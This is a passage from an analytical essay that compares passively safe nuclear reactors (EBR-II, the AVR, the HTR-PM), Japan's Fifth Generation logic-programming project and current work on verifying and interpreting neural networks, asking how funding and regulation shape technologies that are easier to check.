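The tests also had narrow conditions. The pumps had to slow down gradually, so engineers modified their drives to stop them over about 95 seconds. At high power, a much faster stop would have required an emergency shutdown (scram) to keep temperatures within limits, and the team installed a special scram system in case this happened. Planchon and colleagues also calculated that a control rod moving the wrong way could easily overpower the natural feedback. Engineers prevented this by disconnecting the motors that moved the rods.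 The tests therefore showed that EBR-II could survive a loss of cooling under these conditions, but not that it could survive every accident.

### The end of the Integral Fast Reactor

Chernobyl exploded 23 days after the tests. Till (1987) wrote in *The Integral Fast Reactor* that the contrast drew attention to EBR-II. Argonne was already using the reactor to develop the Integral Fast Reactor, a power station that would recycle its own fuel on site. The federal government paid for the research, but American utilities were free to ignore it, and by 1994 no American company had successfully ordered a new reactor of any kind for more than 15 years.

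The government had supported the project mainly for reasons other than safety. The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton Gives Breeder Reactor Ax, Many Scientists Lined Up Against It* reported in February 1994 that the government originally feared a shortage of uranium, and a reactor of this type can produce as much fuel as it uses. Uranium then became cheap. Supporters proposed using the reactor to dispose of nuclear waste, and later to destroy plutonium from dismantled weapons, but expert reviews rejected both ideas, and a congressional staff member called the project "a technology in search of a mission". A National Academy of Sciences panel preferred to burn the plutonium in existing water reactors, which would be cheaper and quicker.

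President Clinton proposed ending the programme in the 1995 budget. In June 1994 the Senate voted 52 to 46 to keep it, but the House had voted three times in two years to end it. AIP's *Recent Developments on DOD, DOE, NSF/NASA Appropriations Bills* (1994) reports that in August negotiators from the two chambers agreed to cancel it. EBR-II closed the same year.

The reactor's supporters and opponents later blamed each other's politics. *Nuclear Pork Barrel* (League of Conservation Voters, 1994), from an environmental group that had campaigned against the reactor, cites a 1991 Energy Department review that ranked it third from last among 23 energy technologies. *Nuclear Qualms* (Haack and White, 2022), a poster from the Idaho laboratory, blames misinformed public fears and says the country lost 28 years. But it also lists Chernobyl among the accidents at light-water reactors, although Chernobyl's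 core was full of graphite and its design was very different from American ones. Public fear of plutonium clearly mattered, but cost was probably the bigger obstacle. Critics expected the reactor to cost more than both water-cooled reactors and gas-fired power stations, so a utility would have had to pay extra for a kind of safety that regulators did not require. American law also caps what nuclear companies pay for harm to the public, which reduces how much money a utility would save by preventing an accident, although it would still lose its plant in a meltdown.

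### Germany's hidden temperatures

Germany built the first pebble-bed reactor, the AVR at Jülich, which produced 46 MW of heat and ran from 1967 to 1988. In one experiment, the cooling stopped and the chain reaction died down as the core got hotter, without anyone shutting the reactor down. For years, supporters of pebble beds cited the AVR as proof that the design could run safely at gas temperatures of up to 950°C.

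But nobody knew how hot the core was. The balls moved slowly downward through it, so engineers could not install ordinary thermometers. In 1986 they began adding 190 special balls containing wires that melted at different temperatures. In many of these balls, all the wires melted. Moormann concluded in *A safety re-evaluation of the AVR pebble bed reactor operation* (2008) that the core had been more than 200°C hotter than calculated. Its maximum temperature is still unknown. The operators learned of the problem only a year before the reactor closed for good.

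Moormann, who worked at the Jülich research centre that published the report, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the heat had driven radioactive strontium and caesium out of the fuel, much of it into loose graphite dust. The graphite balls slid past each other less smoothly than engineers had expected. In dry helium, friction is about four times as high as in moist air, and the balls can wear up to 10,000 times as fast. The experiments that had seemed to support the design had all taken place under low-friction conditions. The simplicity of the safety argument had made this model gap easy to miss.

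The AVR also had a serious leak in 1978, when about 30 tonnes of water ran from the steam generator towards the core. Enough water in the wrong places could have increased the chain reaction. That did not happen, but the accident contaminated the soil under the reactor with strontium. According to Moormann and Streich in *Kugelhaufenreaktoren*, an independent panel's report, *The experimental reactor AVR* (2014), confirmed that serious incidents had been concealed. Moormann had been arguing this since 2006, so he was not a neutral reader of the report.

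The AVR therefore passed its best-known safety test while nobody could verify a basic fact about its normal operation. Passive safety made the removal of decay heat easier to check, but the moving fuel made normal operation harder to check. A water reactor needs more equipment to remove decay heat, but its fuel stays in fixed positions, so engineers can place instruments beside it. Moormann notes that designs with fixed graphite blocks avoid most of the pebble bed's problems.

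Germany's larger pebble-bed plant, the THTR-300, took 14 years to build and produced 300 MW of electricity. Its fuel balls moved mostly down the middle of the core, which got hotter than expected, and hot gas probably damaged metal parts. The plant closed in 1989 after the equivalent of 423 days at full power. The government and industry could not agree on who would cover the financial risk of continuing, and Germany then cut back its pebble-bed research.

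### South Africa's missing customer

South Africa tried the German idea next. Its state-backed company, PBMR, hoped to build 24 plants at home and sell others abroad, according to IOL. PBMR never built a reactor. *South Africa mothballs small nuclear plant scheme* gives the cost as about 9.2 billion rand, or $1.3 billion, of which the government paid 80%.

The South African government stopped providing new money in 2007 and looked for private investors, but nobody replaced its funding. When it ended the project in 2010, it said that PBMR had no "anchor customer", had repeatedly missed its deadlines and might need more than 30 billion rand in additional funding. Westinghouse, the American reactor maker, had withdrawn that May from the consortium through which PBMR hoped to join a US programme. The government also said that any new nuclear stations it built in the near future would use a different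 technology.

Thomas called the 2011 account of South Africa's project "an obituary". South Africa paid for development, but it had no lead customer like RATP that had the money to build a first plant and had committed to buying one. When a design is this expensive to demonstrate, a subsidy that runs out before the first sale has very little lasting effect.

### The Chinese demonstration

China's HTR-PM has come closest to success. Tsinghua University ran a 10 MW test reactor, then designed the HTR-PM from a German concept that Germany had never built. State companies built two reactor modules in Shandong province. Each is rated at 250 MW of heat, and together they drive one turbine of about 200 MW.

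In August and September 2023, Tsinghua's engineers tested each HTR-PM module by switching off all power to its cooling equipment. Dong explains that decay heat escaped by natural processes and neither core melted. The Chemical Engineer's *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* notes that earlier tests of this kind had used reactors no larger than 45 MW. The HTR-PM test extended the evidence to a commercial-scale reactor, which matters because wider and more powerful cores are harder to cool.

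GRS describes the limits of the result. The modules were running at 200 MW, not their rated 250 MW. The shutdown rods also went in, so the test covered the removal of decay heat but not whether the reactor could stop its own chain reaction, as EBR-II had. Engineers also kept the helium under pressure, so the test did not demonstrate that passive cooling would work if the helium escaped, though GRS says simple calculations show it would.

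The HTR-PM entered commercial operation in December 2023, after about eleven years of construction and about six years late. Delay alone makes a reactor much more expensive. If a builder spends the same amount each year and pays 8% interest, the interest adds 51% to the construction cost of an eleven-year project, compared with 17% for a five-year project. Private investors would have found eleven years of construction hard to bear, but the plant's owners were state companies carrying out a national project.

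### What regulators allowed designers to leave out

A simpler safety argument should save money if a regulator accepts it in place of expensive equipment, much as aviation regulators accepted Airbus's proofs in place of some tests. China's regulator did so for the HTR-PM reactor. According to thinc.blog's *First Fool-Proof Nuke?* (2024), Dong told reporters that every earlier commercial reactor had an emergency core cooling system but the HTR-PM has none. The plant also has no pressure-tight containment, the heavy building that encloses most water reactors. It relies instead on fuel coatings to hold in radioactive material and on filters to catch the small amounts that escape.

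Moormann thinks this credit goes too far. He argues that pebble-bed designers leave out the gastight building because the huge core is already so expensive, and that a pebble bed would need one to meet German radiation limits. Later tests of the whole program may still catch a mistake in Airbus's proof of a function, but if the argument about a reactor's fuel is wrong, there is no gastight building to contain what escapes. The AVR's temperatures make that a serious worry, although the HTR-PM heats its helium to only 750°C, compared with 950°C in the AVR, and its fuel is more modern.

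American regulators have been more cautious, partly because their rules were developed around water reactors. In 2018 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted in principle that other designs could rely on several barriers, such as fuel coatings, instead of one pressure-tight building. A 2023 rule let operators of small reactors plan for emergencies over a smaller area if they could show that an accident would do less harm. But the NRC still requires a complete safety argument, and in 2022 it rejected an application from Oklo, a company developing a small sodium-cooled reactor similar to EBR-II, because Oklo had not provided enough information about possible accidents and safety systems.

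This caution is reasonable, because "inherently safe" is too strong a claim. GRS says the International Atomic Energy Agency advised against applying the phrase to a whole reactor as early as the 1990s. A pebble bed may be unable to melt but still be vulnerable to air or water entering the core. Sodium does not boil away, but it burns in air and reacts violently with water. EBR-II handled it successfully for 30 years, but at Monju, a Japanese sodium-cooled reactor, a leak caused a fire in 1995. No radioactive material escaped, but the operator tried to conceal video of the damage, and Monju barely ran again before the government decided in 2016 to scrap it. Passive safety worked for the accidents that designers had analysed, but other problems closed the plants.

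### American money and the July deadline

The US government returned to both designs in 2020. Its Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program chose TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, and X-energy, which plans four pebble-bed modules at a chemical works in Texas. The government offered TerraPower about $2 billion and X-energy about $1.2 billion, roughly half of the expected cost. Both companies aimed to have their reactors running by about 2028. TerraPower postponed its start by at least two years after Russia invaded Ukraine, because Russia was the only commercial supplier of the more highly enriched uranium that its reactor needs. Wide use has also given water reactors well-established fuel suppliers.

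A second programme aimed for speed. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to authorise at least three advanced reactors outside its national laboratories and set a goal for each to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The companies had to pay for their own reactors. *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) reported at the start of July that a third reactor had met the goal. A fourth, from Aalo Atomics, followed on 4 July. *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (Patel, 2026) calls it a "critical test reactor".

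The announcements are much weaker evidence of passive safety than they may seem. The Department of Energy described the first reactor, from Antares, as having reached criticality at "zero power". It used the same term for the second, from Valar Atomics (Department of Energy, 2026), and for Aalo's reactor. At zero power, a reactor sustains a chain reaction but produces almost no heat. It therefore builds up almost no decay heat and can't be used to test whether the core cools by itself. The tests do show that the companies could obtain fuel, assemble a core and predict its behaviour well enough to start it. The tests of EBR-II and the HTR-PM were much harder, because those reactors had to lose their cooling after running at high power.

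The programme also changed who checked the designs. A commercial power station normally needs a licence from the NRC, an independent commission, but the Energy Department authorised these reactors itself while also trying to meet the deadline. In a separate order, Trump told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Faster decisions would help every kind of reactor, including large water-cooled ones, so they give no particular advantage to designs that are easier to verify. They could even favour designs that are harder to verify, if reviewers have less time to look for problems like the AVR's.

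In July the department published a fact sheet called *The Golden Era of American Nuclear Energy Has Arrived* (2026), but the title was premature. The pilot programme had produced working cores by then, but a core is only part of a power station, and the owners of the THTR-300 abandoned it even after it had run for years.

### Who wants to buy one

Technology companies may now become the customers that PBMR never found. They need large amounts of steady electricity for data centres, and some can afford to pay extra for it. In 2024 Amazon invested in X-energy, and Google agreed to buy power from a series of reactors planned by Kairos Power. The Kairos reactors use coated fuel like the pebble bed's but are cooled with molten salt. Orders for several identical reactors could lower costs through experience, which a single demonstration cannot do.

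But these companies mainly want power, and they will buy it from water reactors too. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of an undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner could restart it. *Nuclear developers hit Trump's July 4 deadline* (Patteson, 2026) reports that the Trump administration also planned $17.5 billion in loans for ten large reactors, more than five times what it had offered TerraPower and X-energy together.

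Water reactors have also become safer. Westinghouse's AP1000 stores water above the reactor and uses gravity and natural circulation to cool the core for three days without power or operator action. A utility can therefore get some passive safety without giving up the output of a large water-cooled core. The first two AP1000s in America cost more than $30 billion together and were about seven years late. But the design still narrows a pebble bed's advantage, and utilities already know how to run water reactors.

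In China, the pebble bed has a more specific use as a source of industrial heat. GRS reports that the coolant in a conventional water reactor stays below about 330°C, while helium in the HTR-PM reaches 750°C. According to IFLScience, Tsinghua's team says its next projects will use the same standard module to supply the petrochemical industry with electricity and steam at up to 500°C. That gives factories a reason to buy the reactor even if they don't value its safety.

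The follow-on plants are still a small part of China's nuclear programme. GRS counted 45 reactors that had entered commercial operation there since 2010, nearly all of them cooled by pressurised water. In August 2024 the government approved a project at Xuwei, on the east coast, with two large pressurised water reactors and one unit of six pebble-bed modules. The water reactors will produce most of the steam, and the pebble-bed unit will heat it to the temperature the chemical works needs.

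## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a programme to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. The computer's programs would consist of logical statements, and hundreds of processors would work together to draw conclusions from them. The Fifth Generation project is the clearest past case of a government choosing an approach to AI and funding all of its development, from the programming language to the machines. The researchers built working computers, but few other people used them, and AI later succeeded through other methods.

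### Programs made of logic

An ordinary program is a list of commands that change the contents of memory, so anyone analysing it has to follow those changes step by step. A logic program states facts and rules, and the computer searches for answers. This is a complete program in Prolog, the best-known logic language, which French researchers created in 1972:

```
flight(lisbon, paris).
flight(paris, tokyo).
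trip(A, C) :- flight(A, B), flight(B, C).
```

The first two lines record flights. The third is a rule that there is a trip from A to C if there are flights from A to some city B and from B to C. If a user asks for trips from Lisbon, the computer returns Tokyo. The same program also works backwards, returning Lisbon when the user asks which cities have a trip to Tokyo.

A reader can check each line separately. If both flights exist and the rule is true, every trip the program finds is real, whatever order the computer searches in. In *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, Kowalski (1982) gave further reasons to expect reliable software. Programmers could run a specification written in logic and correct its mistakes early. They could then transform it into a faster program by steps that preserve its meaning, much as engineers refine a model in the B method. A tester could also ask for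 all of a program's input-output pairs instead of trying one input at a time. And a logic program can list the rules it used to reach an answer, which is roughly what researchers now want from AI models built to be inspected.

Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, also described two weaknesses of Prolog. In one example, a database of bicycle parts included the true rule that if x is part of y and y is part of z, then x is part of z. When a user asked for all the parts of a bicycle, Prolog found the wheel and the brakes, then ran forever without reaching the tyre. Prolog also treated anything it could not derive as false, an assumption Kowalski called "extremely dangerous". If nobody had entered the pedals, it would answer that they were not part of the bicycle. Checking that every line is true therefore doesn't show that the program will finish or that its negative answers are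 correct.

### How much verification mattered

The plan came from a committee of academics, government researchers and managers from most of Japan's large computer makers. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) set out the committee's goals. Japan would lead other countries instead of catching up with them, and the new computers would help it to save energy and care for an ageing population. The computers would translate between languages with 90% accuracy, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translators. They would also take dictation with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and play the board game Go as well as a good amateur.

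Verification was a small part of the project. JIPDEC listed four ways to make software easier to produce, one of which was a language "capable of program verification". Verification work belonged mainly to "intelligent programming", one of 26 research themes. Under this theme, a computer would assemble a program from a user's requirements and then use logical inference to check that the program met them.

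Later accounts of the project's aims gave verification even less prominence. In *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project, outline of plan and results*, Kurozumi (1991) described the objective as new computer technologies, "especially parallel processing and inference technologies". According to Kowalski, Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the planning group on theory, chose logic programming because it brought together trends in software engineering, databases, computer design and AI. MITI was therefore mainly paying for capability and hoped that more reliable software would come with it. The project is good evidence about whether public money can establish a paradigm for AI, but much weaker evidence about whether users will accept a less capable system because it is easier to verify.

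### What the money bought

MITI and private companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to run the project. MITI covered the whole research budget, according to an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the planners, reproduced in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). He puts the budget at about 8 billion yen for the first three years, 22 billion for the next four and 25 billion for the last four. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million. Michard reports that ICOT grew from about 40 researchers to about 200, including foreign visitors. Many were engineers on loan from companies.

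The planners measured speed in logical inferences per second, where one inference is roughly one use of a rule. They estimated that the computers of 1981 ran at 10,000 to 100,000, and aimed for 100 million to a billion on a machine with about 1,000 processors. ICOT's largest machine had 512. Furukawa's figures imply about 200,000 inferences a second for each processor, so the whole machine could reach about 100 million, the bottom of the target range, if every processor stayed busy.

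Keeping many processors busy is hard because they often have to wait for each other's results. ICOT reported that its theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one. In *Report on ICOT*, Stickel (1992) says that the program took three hours to solve an open mathematical problem that would have taken a single processor a month. These were substantial achievements in parallel computing, regardless of how the larger plan turned out.

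### The rival programmes

Other governments feared that Japan would take over the computer industry, as it seemed to be doing with memory chips. In the United States, companies formed a joint research centre, MCC, and DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. DARPA spent about $1 billion over a decade on AI and fast computers, including an attempt at a self-driving military vehicle. Britain's Alvey programme, also begun in 1983, had about £350 million from government and industry, some of which went to formal methods. The European Community followed in 1984 with ESPRIT, which paid companies and universities in different countries to work together.

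These programmes funded many approaches, and none based everything else on a single logic language. They also failed to produce computers with anything like human understanding, which suggests that MITI's choice of language was not the main reason it could not achieve its most ambitious goals.

### From Prolog to KL1

ICOT began with Prolog, which works through its rules one at a time and so wastes a machine with hundreds of processors. Ehud Shapiro, a visiting researcher, developed a concurrent version, in which many parts of a program run at once. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT then designed a simpler language, GHC, which became the core of the project's own language, KL1.

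The new languages used what *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* calls committed choice. Suppose someone adds a flight from Lisbon to Madrid to the example, and no flights leave Madrid. If Prolog tries Madrid first, it reaches a dead end, goes back and tries Paris. A committed-choice program picks one rule whose opening condition holds and discards the others. It could pick Madrid and then fail, even though there is a route to Tokyo. Its positive answers still follow from the rules, but it may miss others, so programmers have to think about the order of events again.

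This change removed part of what had made logic programs attractive to analyse. But Stickel found that KL1 made it easy to avoid synchronisation errors, which occur when one part of a program uses a value before another part has finished with it. Such errors are among the hardest to find by testing. The change may have made parallel programs more reliable overall, though ICOT was not required to prove it.

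### Why so few people used it

Much of ICOT's software ran only on ICOT's machines. The institute released it for free, but Furukawa admitted that outsiders would find it difficult to run. A version of KL1 for ordinary Unix computers was good enough for learning the language but too slow and limited for large programs. Universities that wanted to try the software seriously therefore needed ICOT's machines, which were hard to buy.

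The manufacturers could have solved this by selling the machines. They had helped plan the project and lent it engineers, but they had no obligation to turn the results into products. According to *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), a critical account, they refused. MITI never had the power over buyers that the Pentagon claimed with its Ada mandate, and it did not promise to buy the machines itself.

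The companies' refusal made commercial sense. Makers of general-purpose chips could spread the cost of each new design over millions of sales, while a logic machine would have sold in small numbers. Furukawa estimated that ICOT's last parallel machine was about two and a half times as fast per processor as the one before. Meanwhile, the number of circuits on a chip was quadrupling every three years, so even a special machine that started well ahead would have been hard to keep ahead.

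Gallaire writes in *Report on FGCS Project* that he had never expected the most ambitious parts of the plan to succeed, but did expect "actual use" of some of the technology by the end of the project. He found few real applications and no direct effect on computer manufacturers. Gallaire was a logic-programming researcher himself, so this criticism did not come from a competing school of research.

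When the main project ended in 1993, MITI funded two more years of work to spread the results. During that time, ICOT developed KLIC, a version of KL1 for ordinary Unix machines (Uchida, 1994, *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project*). KLIC removed the need for special hardware, but it came more than a decade after the project began. ICOT closed in March 1995, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*.

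### The knowledge nobody could write down

ICOT's machines disappeared because the hardware was expensive, but Prolog did not take over AI either, even though it already ran well on ordinary computers. The more basic problem was probably the amount of knowledge required. A logic program can only reason from facts and rules that someone has given it, and the tasks in the plan needed an enormous number of them.

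JIPDEC's planners knew that entering this knowledge took a lot of labour. They listed it as one of three reasons why AI had not become practical, but judged slow computers to be the most serious. They planned for a knowledge base of 20,000 rules, which would contain about 200 million pairs, and any pair might interact in a way that the people who wrote the rules had not foreseen. Faster inference does not help people foresee these interactions, or write down knowledge that is hard to put into words, which includes much of what a translator or a Go player knows.

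The theorem prover did well because mathematics is an exception, in that a few axioms contain everything a proof needs and the hard part is searching for the proof. Neural networks, which learn from examples, eventually succeeded at translation, dictation and Go. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from human games and from playing against itself.

### The case for the defence

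Stickel thought ICOT's objectives were "fundamentally right". Its research on logic programming matched work at leading institutions elsewhere, and it had trained engineers who might take the methods back to their companies. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) also credits the project with many results in parallel machines, databases and automated reasoning. Work on its languages continues. Shapiro's *GLP* (2026) presents a new concurrent logic language for AI.

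This is a fair defence of ICOT as a research institute. At about $38 million a year, it was cheaper than DARPA's programme, and parallel computing did become normal. But MITI had set out to change what the computer industry built, and that did not change outside the funded projects.

Stickel blamed industry's resistance to new methods, and pointed out that MS-DOS and C had succeeded for reasons other than technical merit. Such lock-in made it harder to sell a new language and a new computer together, but it doesn't explain why neural networks, which were also unfashionable in 1982, later overcame the same resistance.

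### When funders gave up on neural networks

By then, American funders had helped to sideline another approach, neural networks. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used military money to develop an early one, the perceptron. It multiplied each input by a weight, added the results and output "yes" if the total passed a threshold. It learned by adjusting the weights after each mistake, so nobody had to write rules for it.

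In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such networks could not do. A small example is to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the weights be u and v and the threshold t. The perceptron must say "yes" to either input alone, so u > t and v > t. It must say "no" when both are off, so t ≥ 0. But then

u + v > 2t ≥ t,

and it wrongly says "yes" when both are on. A network with an extra layer can solve the problem. In 1969, however, researchers had no widely known way to train one, and Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would not help much.

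Funding for neural networks in America then largely stopped. The usual explanation is that the book had shown the approach was hopeless. Olazaran, a sociologist who studied the dispute, argues that researchers could reasonably have read the evidence in other ways. He says the hopeless reading became the official one because symbolic AI, the family of methods that includes logic programming, had gained its own institutions and system for allocating money. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, he quotes a Navy research official who described support for Rosenblatt as small compared with the Pentagon's spending on symbolic AI. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the website Daily Papert, Papert complained that the standard history had cast him in a fairy tale, though he admitted that he was not neutral.

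Interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s, when researchers popularised back-propagation, a method that calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. By the end of the decade, DARPA was funding neural network research again. MITI's next programme, Real World Computing, also included neural networks.

It is hard to tell how long the loss of funding delayed progress. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an online history, argues that useful networks twenty years earlier would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. The reader is probably right about large networks, but researchers could have worked out better training methods on small ones. The funders may have delayed the theory by a decade or more and useful products by much less.

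Steering researchers away from neural networks cost far less than MITI's attempt to promote its preferred technology. Neural-network researchers were few and depended on a handful of funders, who only had to stop funding them. MITI had to persuade manufacturers, programmers and customers, who all had alternatives. But withholding funds worked only while neural networks were weak. Once networks could do useful things on ordinary computers, researchers no longer needed approval from the funders who had turned them down.

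Symbolic AI also had more than fifteen years with little competition from neural networks, and several governments spent heavily on it for part of that time. In Arthur's model of lock-in, such a lead should have grown. But hand-written rules gained too little from wider use, because each new rule made a large collection harder to maintain. Neural networks improved with more data and with faster chips, which the rest of the computer industry was already paying for.

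## AI models built to be inspected

Neural networks overtook the readable logic programs of Japan's Fifth Generation project, and researchers have since tried to make learned models easier to check. The capability penalty is close to zero for some tasks, but one carefully measured design for language models needs at least a hundred times as much computing as an ordinary model.

A model can be easier to inspect without carrying any guarantee. People can inspect a model if they can follow how it turns an input into an output, whereas a guarantee requires a proof that the model meets a specification. An inspector may understand a model perfectly and find that it is wrong. It is also possible to prove a limit on a network's output without revealing anything about how the network works.

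### Why a trained network resists proof

Each unit in a modern neural network adds up weighted inputs, as the perceptron did, and then applies a simple function. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A verifier can prove a limit on the network's output by calculating with ranges instead of single values, as Astrée does for flight-control software.

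Suppose a tiny network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and its specification requires an output of at most 1.5. The network meets the specification because only one term can be positive at a time, and neither can exceed 1. But a method called interval bounds can't prove this. It calculates each term's range separately, 0 to 1, and adds the ranges to get 0 to 2. The output could only reach 2 if both terms equaled 1 for the same x, which is impossible.

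The error tends to grow with each layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) compares a calculation that partly uses interval bounds with a more precise method. The results differed by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and up to about 790 in a six-layer one.

The more precise method keeps track of x by drawing a straight line above each ReLU. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. Therefore

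ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1,

which proves the property. But the lines are loose too. At x = 0 both stand at ½, while the true values are 0. In a large network this slack builds up until the verifier has to split the problem into cases, such as x ≥ 0 and x < 0, within which each ReLU is exactly a straight line. Every extra unit that needs splitting can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce more than a million billion. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

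Writing the specification may be harder still. To prove that a network recognises cats, a developer would first have to define mathematically which pictures show a cat. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that with such a definition "we probably would not need a neural network anymore".

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers therefore prove narrower properties, and an annual competition gives a good idea of which ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and 3,618 problems. Many of the problems concern local robustness, meaning that a network should give an image the same label when the brightness of its pixels changes slightly. Others concern networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision, predict how long an aircraft part will last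 or keep a small drone stable. All these properties are statements about numbers, so people can write them down exactly.

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was also the largest a year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. This figure overstates how far verification has advanced, because some of the 18 problems set for that network allowed only a single pixel to change. Modern language models use an architecture called the transformer, and the competition's two image-recognising transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers had made them unusually shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them.

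*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports that verifiers for transformers can now handle models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. But they prove very little about such models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether attention, the mechanism that relates each word to earlier ones, stays stable under tiny disturbances in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. With disturbances of 0.001, the method certified stability in roughly half of the cases it checked in the model's second layer. This result covers only part of the model's calculation, and it doesn't show that anything the model writes is true or harmless.

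Proving that a property holds for everything a language model might write is far out of reach for now. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers may have to try all of them. A verifier that examines the weights can sometimes avoid this, but only for a set of texts with a simple mathematical description, and the set of all requests that could lead to serious harm doesn't have one.

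Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, and the competition directly measures the penalty for doing so. Ladner and colleagues report these results for image classifiers trained to be provably robust. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255.

| Network, tested on CIFAR-10 | Brightness change allowed | Correct on unchanged pictures | Correct and proved robust |
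|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Wide | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| Standard width | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Wide | 8 | 57.7% | 34.6% |

Ordinary networks get more than 95% of these pictures right. Protecting a network against a change too small for most people to notice therefore lowers its accuracy by about ten percentage points, and protecting it against a larger change lowers it by nearly forty. At the smaller change, the wide network was more accurate than the standard one but harder to verify. With up to 1,000 seconds per picture, the verifier ran out of time on 14% of pictures for the wide network and 7% for the standard one.

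Verifiers are programs and have bugs too. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, and it includes problems with known answers to catch faulty tools. AI has made verifiers much easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck with Anthropic's Claude Code in two months, and it came second. But a verifier that is easier to build still has to deal with all those cases, so larger networks will probably need better methods as well.

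### Simple models for tables

For data that comes in tables, such as credit histories and hospital records, models that users can inspect may be just as accurate as those they can't. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued this in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its formula is secret, and it can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information.

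Rudin and colleagues used an algorithm to search for a short list of rules that did the same job. The list it produced predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- of any age with more than three previous offences.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant's lawyer can check in a minute whether a clerk applied the rules correctly, and can object that they treat young men harshly. Inspection lets people argue about the actual rules, though it doesn't settle whether they are fair.

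Rudin's explanation for such results is that many models often fit the same data almost equally well. If there are thousands of them, at least one is likely to be simple. This explanation is plausible when each column of the data already means something, like age or blood pressure. It is much less convincing for photographs or text, where a single pixel or letter means almost nothing and the model has to build its own concepts.

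People often choose complex models even where simple ones are just as good. Finding the best short list of rules can take more expertise than training a standard model. A company also has little reason to look for one, because it can charge for a secret formula but can hardly charge for three lines that anyone can copy. Simple models mostly benefit defendants and patients, who don't choose the software.

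### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

Rudin was arguing partly against a chart in DARPA's call for proposals for its Explainable AI programme. The chart plotted performance against explainability. On it, deep neural networks performed best and were hardest to explain, while decision trees, which are close relatives of Rudin's rules, performed worst and were easiest to explain. The programme aimed to overcome this trade-off, but nobody had measured it properly, and Rudin objected that the chart did not represent any actual data.

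The programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Some teams changed neural networks so that they learned features people could name, and others built models with a more readable structure. Others left the original model alone and fitted a simpler explanation to its behaviour. The teams then tested the results on people, which earlier researchers had seldom done on such a scale. In a typical experiment, one group saw an AI system's recommendations and another saw the same recommendations with explanations. The researchers compared how well the groups performed, how much they trusted the system and whether they could predict what it would do.

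DARPA's own retrospective (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports about 12,700 participants, most of whom took part without a researcher guiding them. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and explanations that took a lot of effort to understand could make it worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, which is encouraging because users are safer when they can spot mistakes.

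Explaining a model is still far from verifying it. An explanation fitted to a model afterwards may be easy to understand but not match what the model does. Rudin pointed out that an explanation that matched perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. A bank could therefore give customers pleasing explanations of a model that neither the bank nor anyone else had checked.

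DARPA paid for the research, and nobody had to use the results. The programme gave a growing field its name, a set of methods and a better idea of how to test them, but it did not change which models companies built. After it ended, the industry moved to much larger language models, which were harder to explain than the networks that had worried DARPA.

### Models that work through named concepts

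Concept-bottleneck models change the network itself. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to estimate the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays. Each network first scored features that doctors recognise, such as bone spurs, and then estimated severity from those scores alone. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct that score and get a new estimate.

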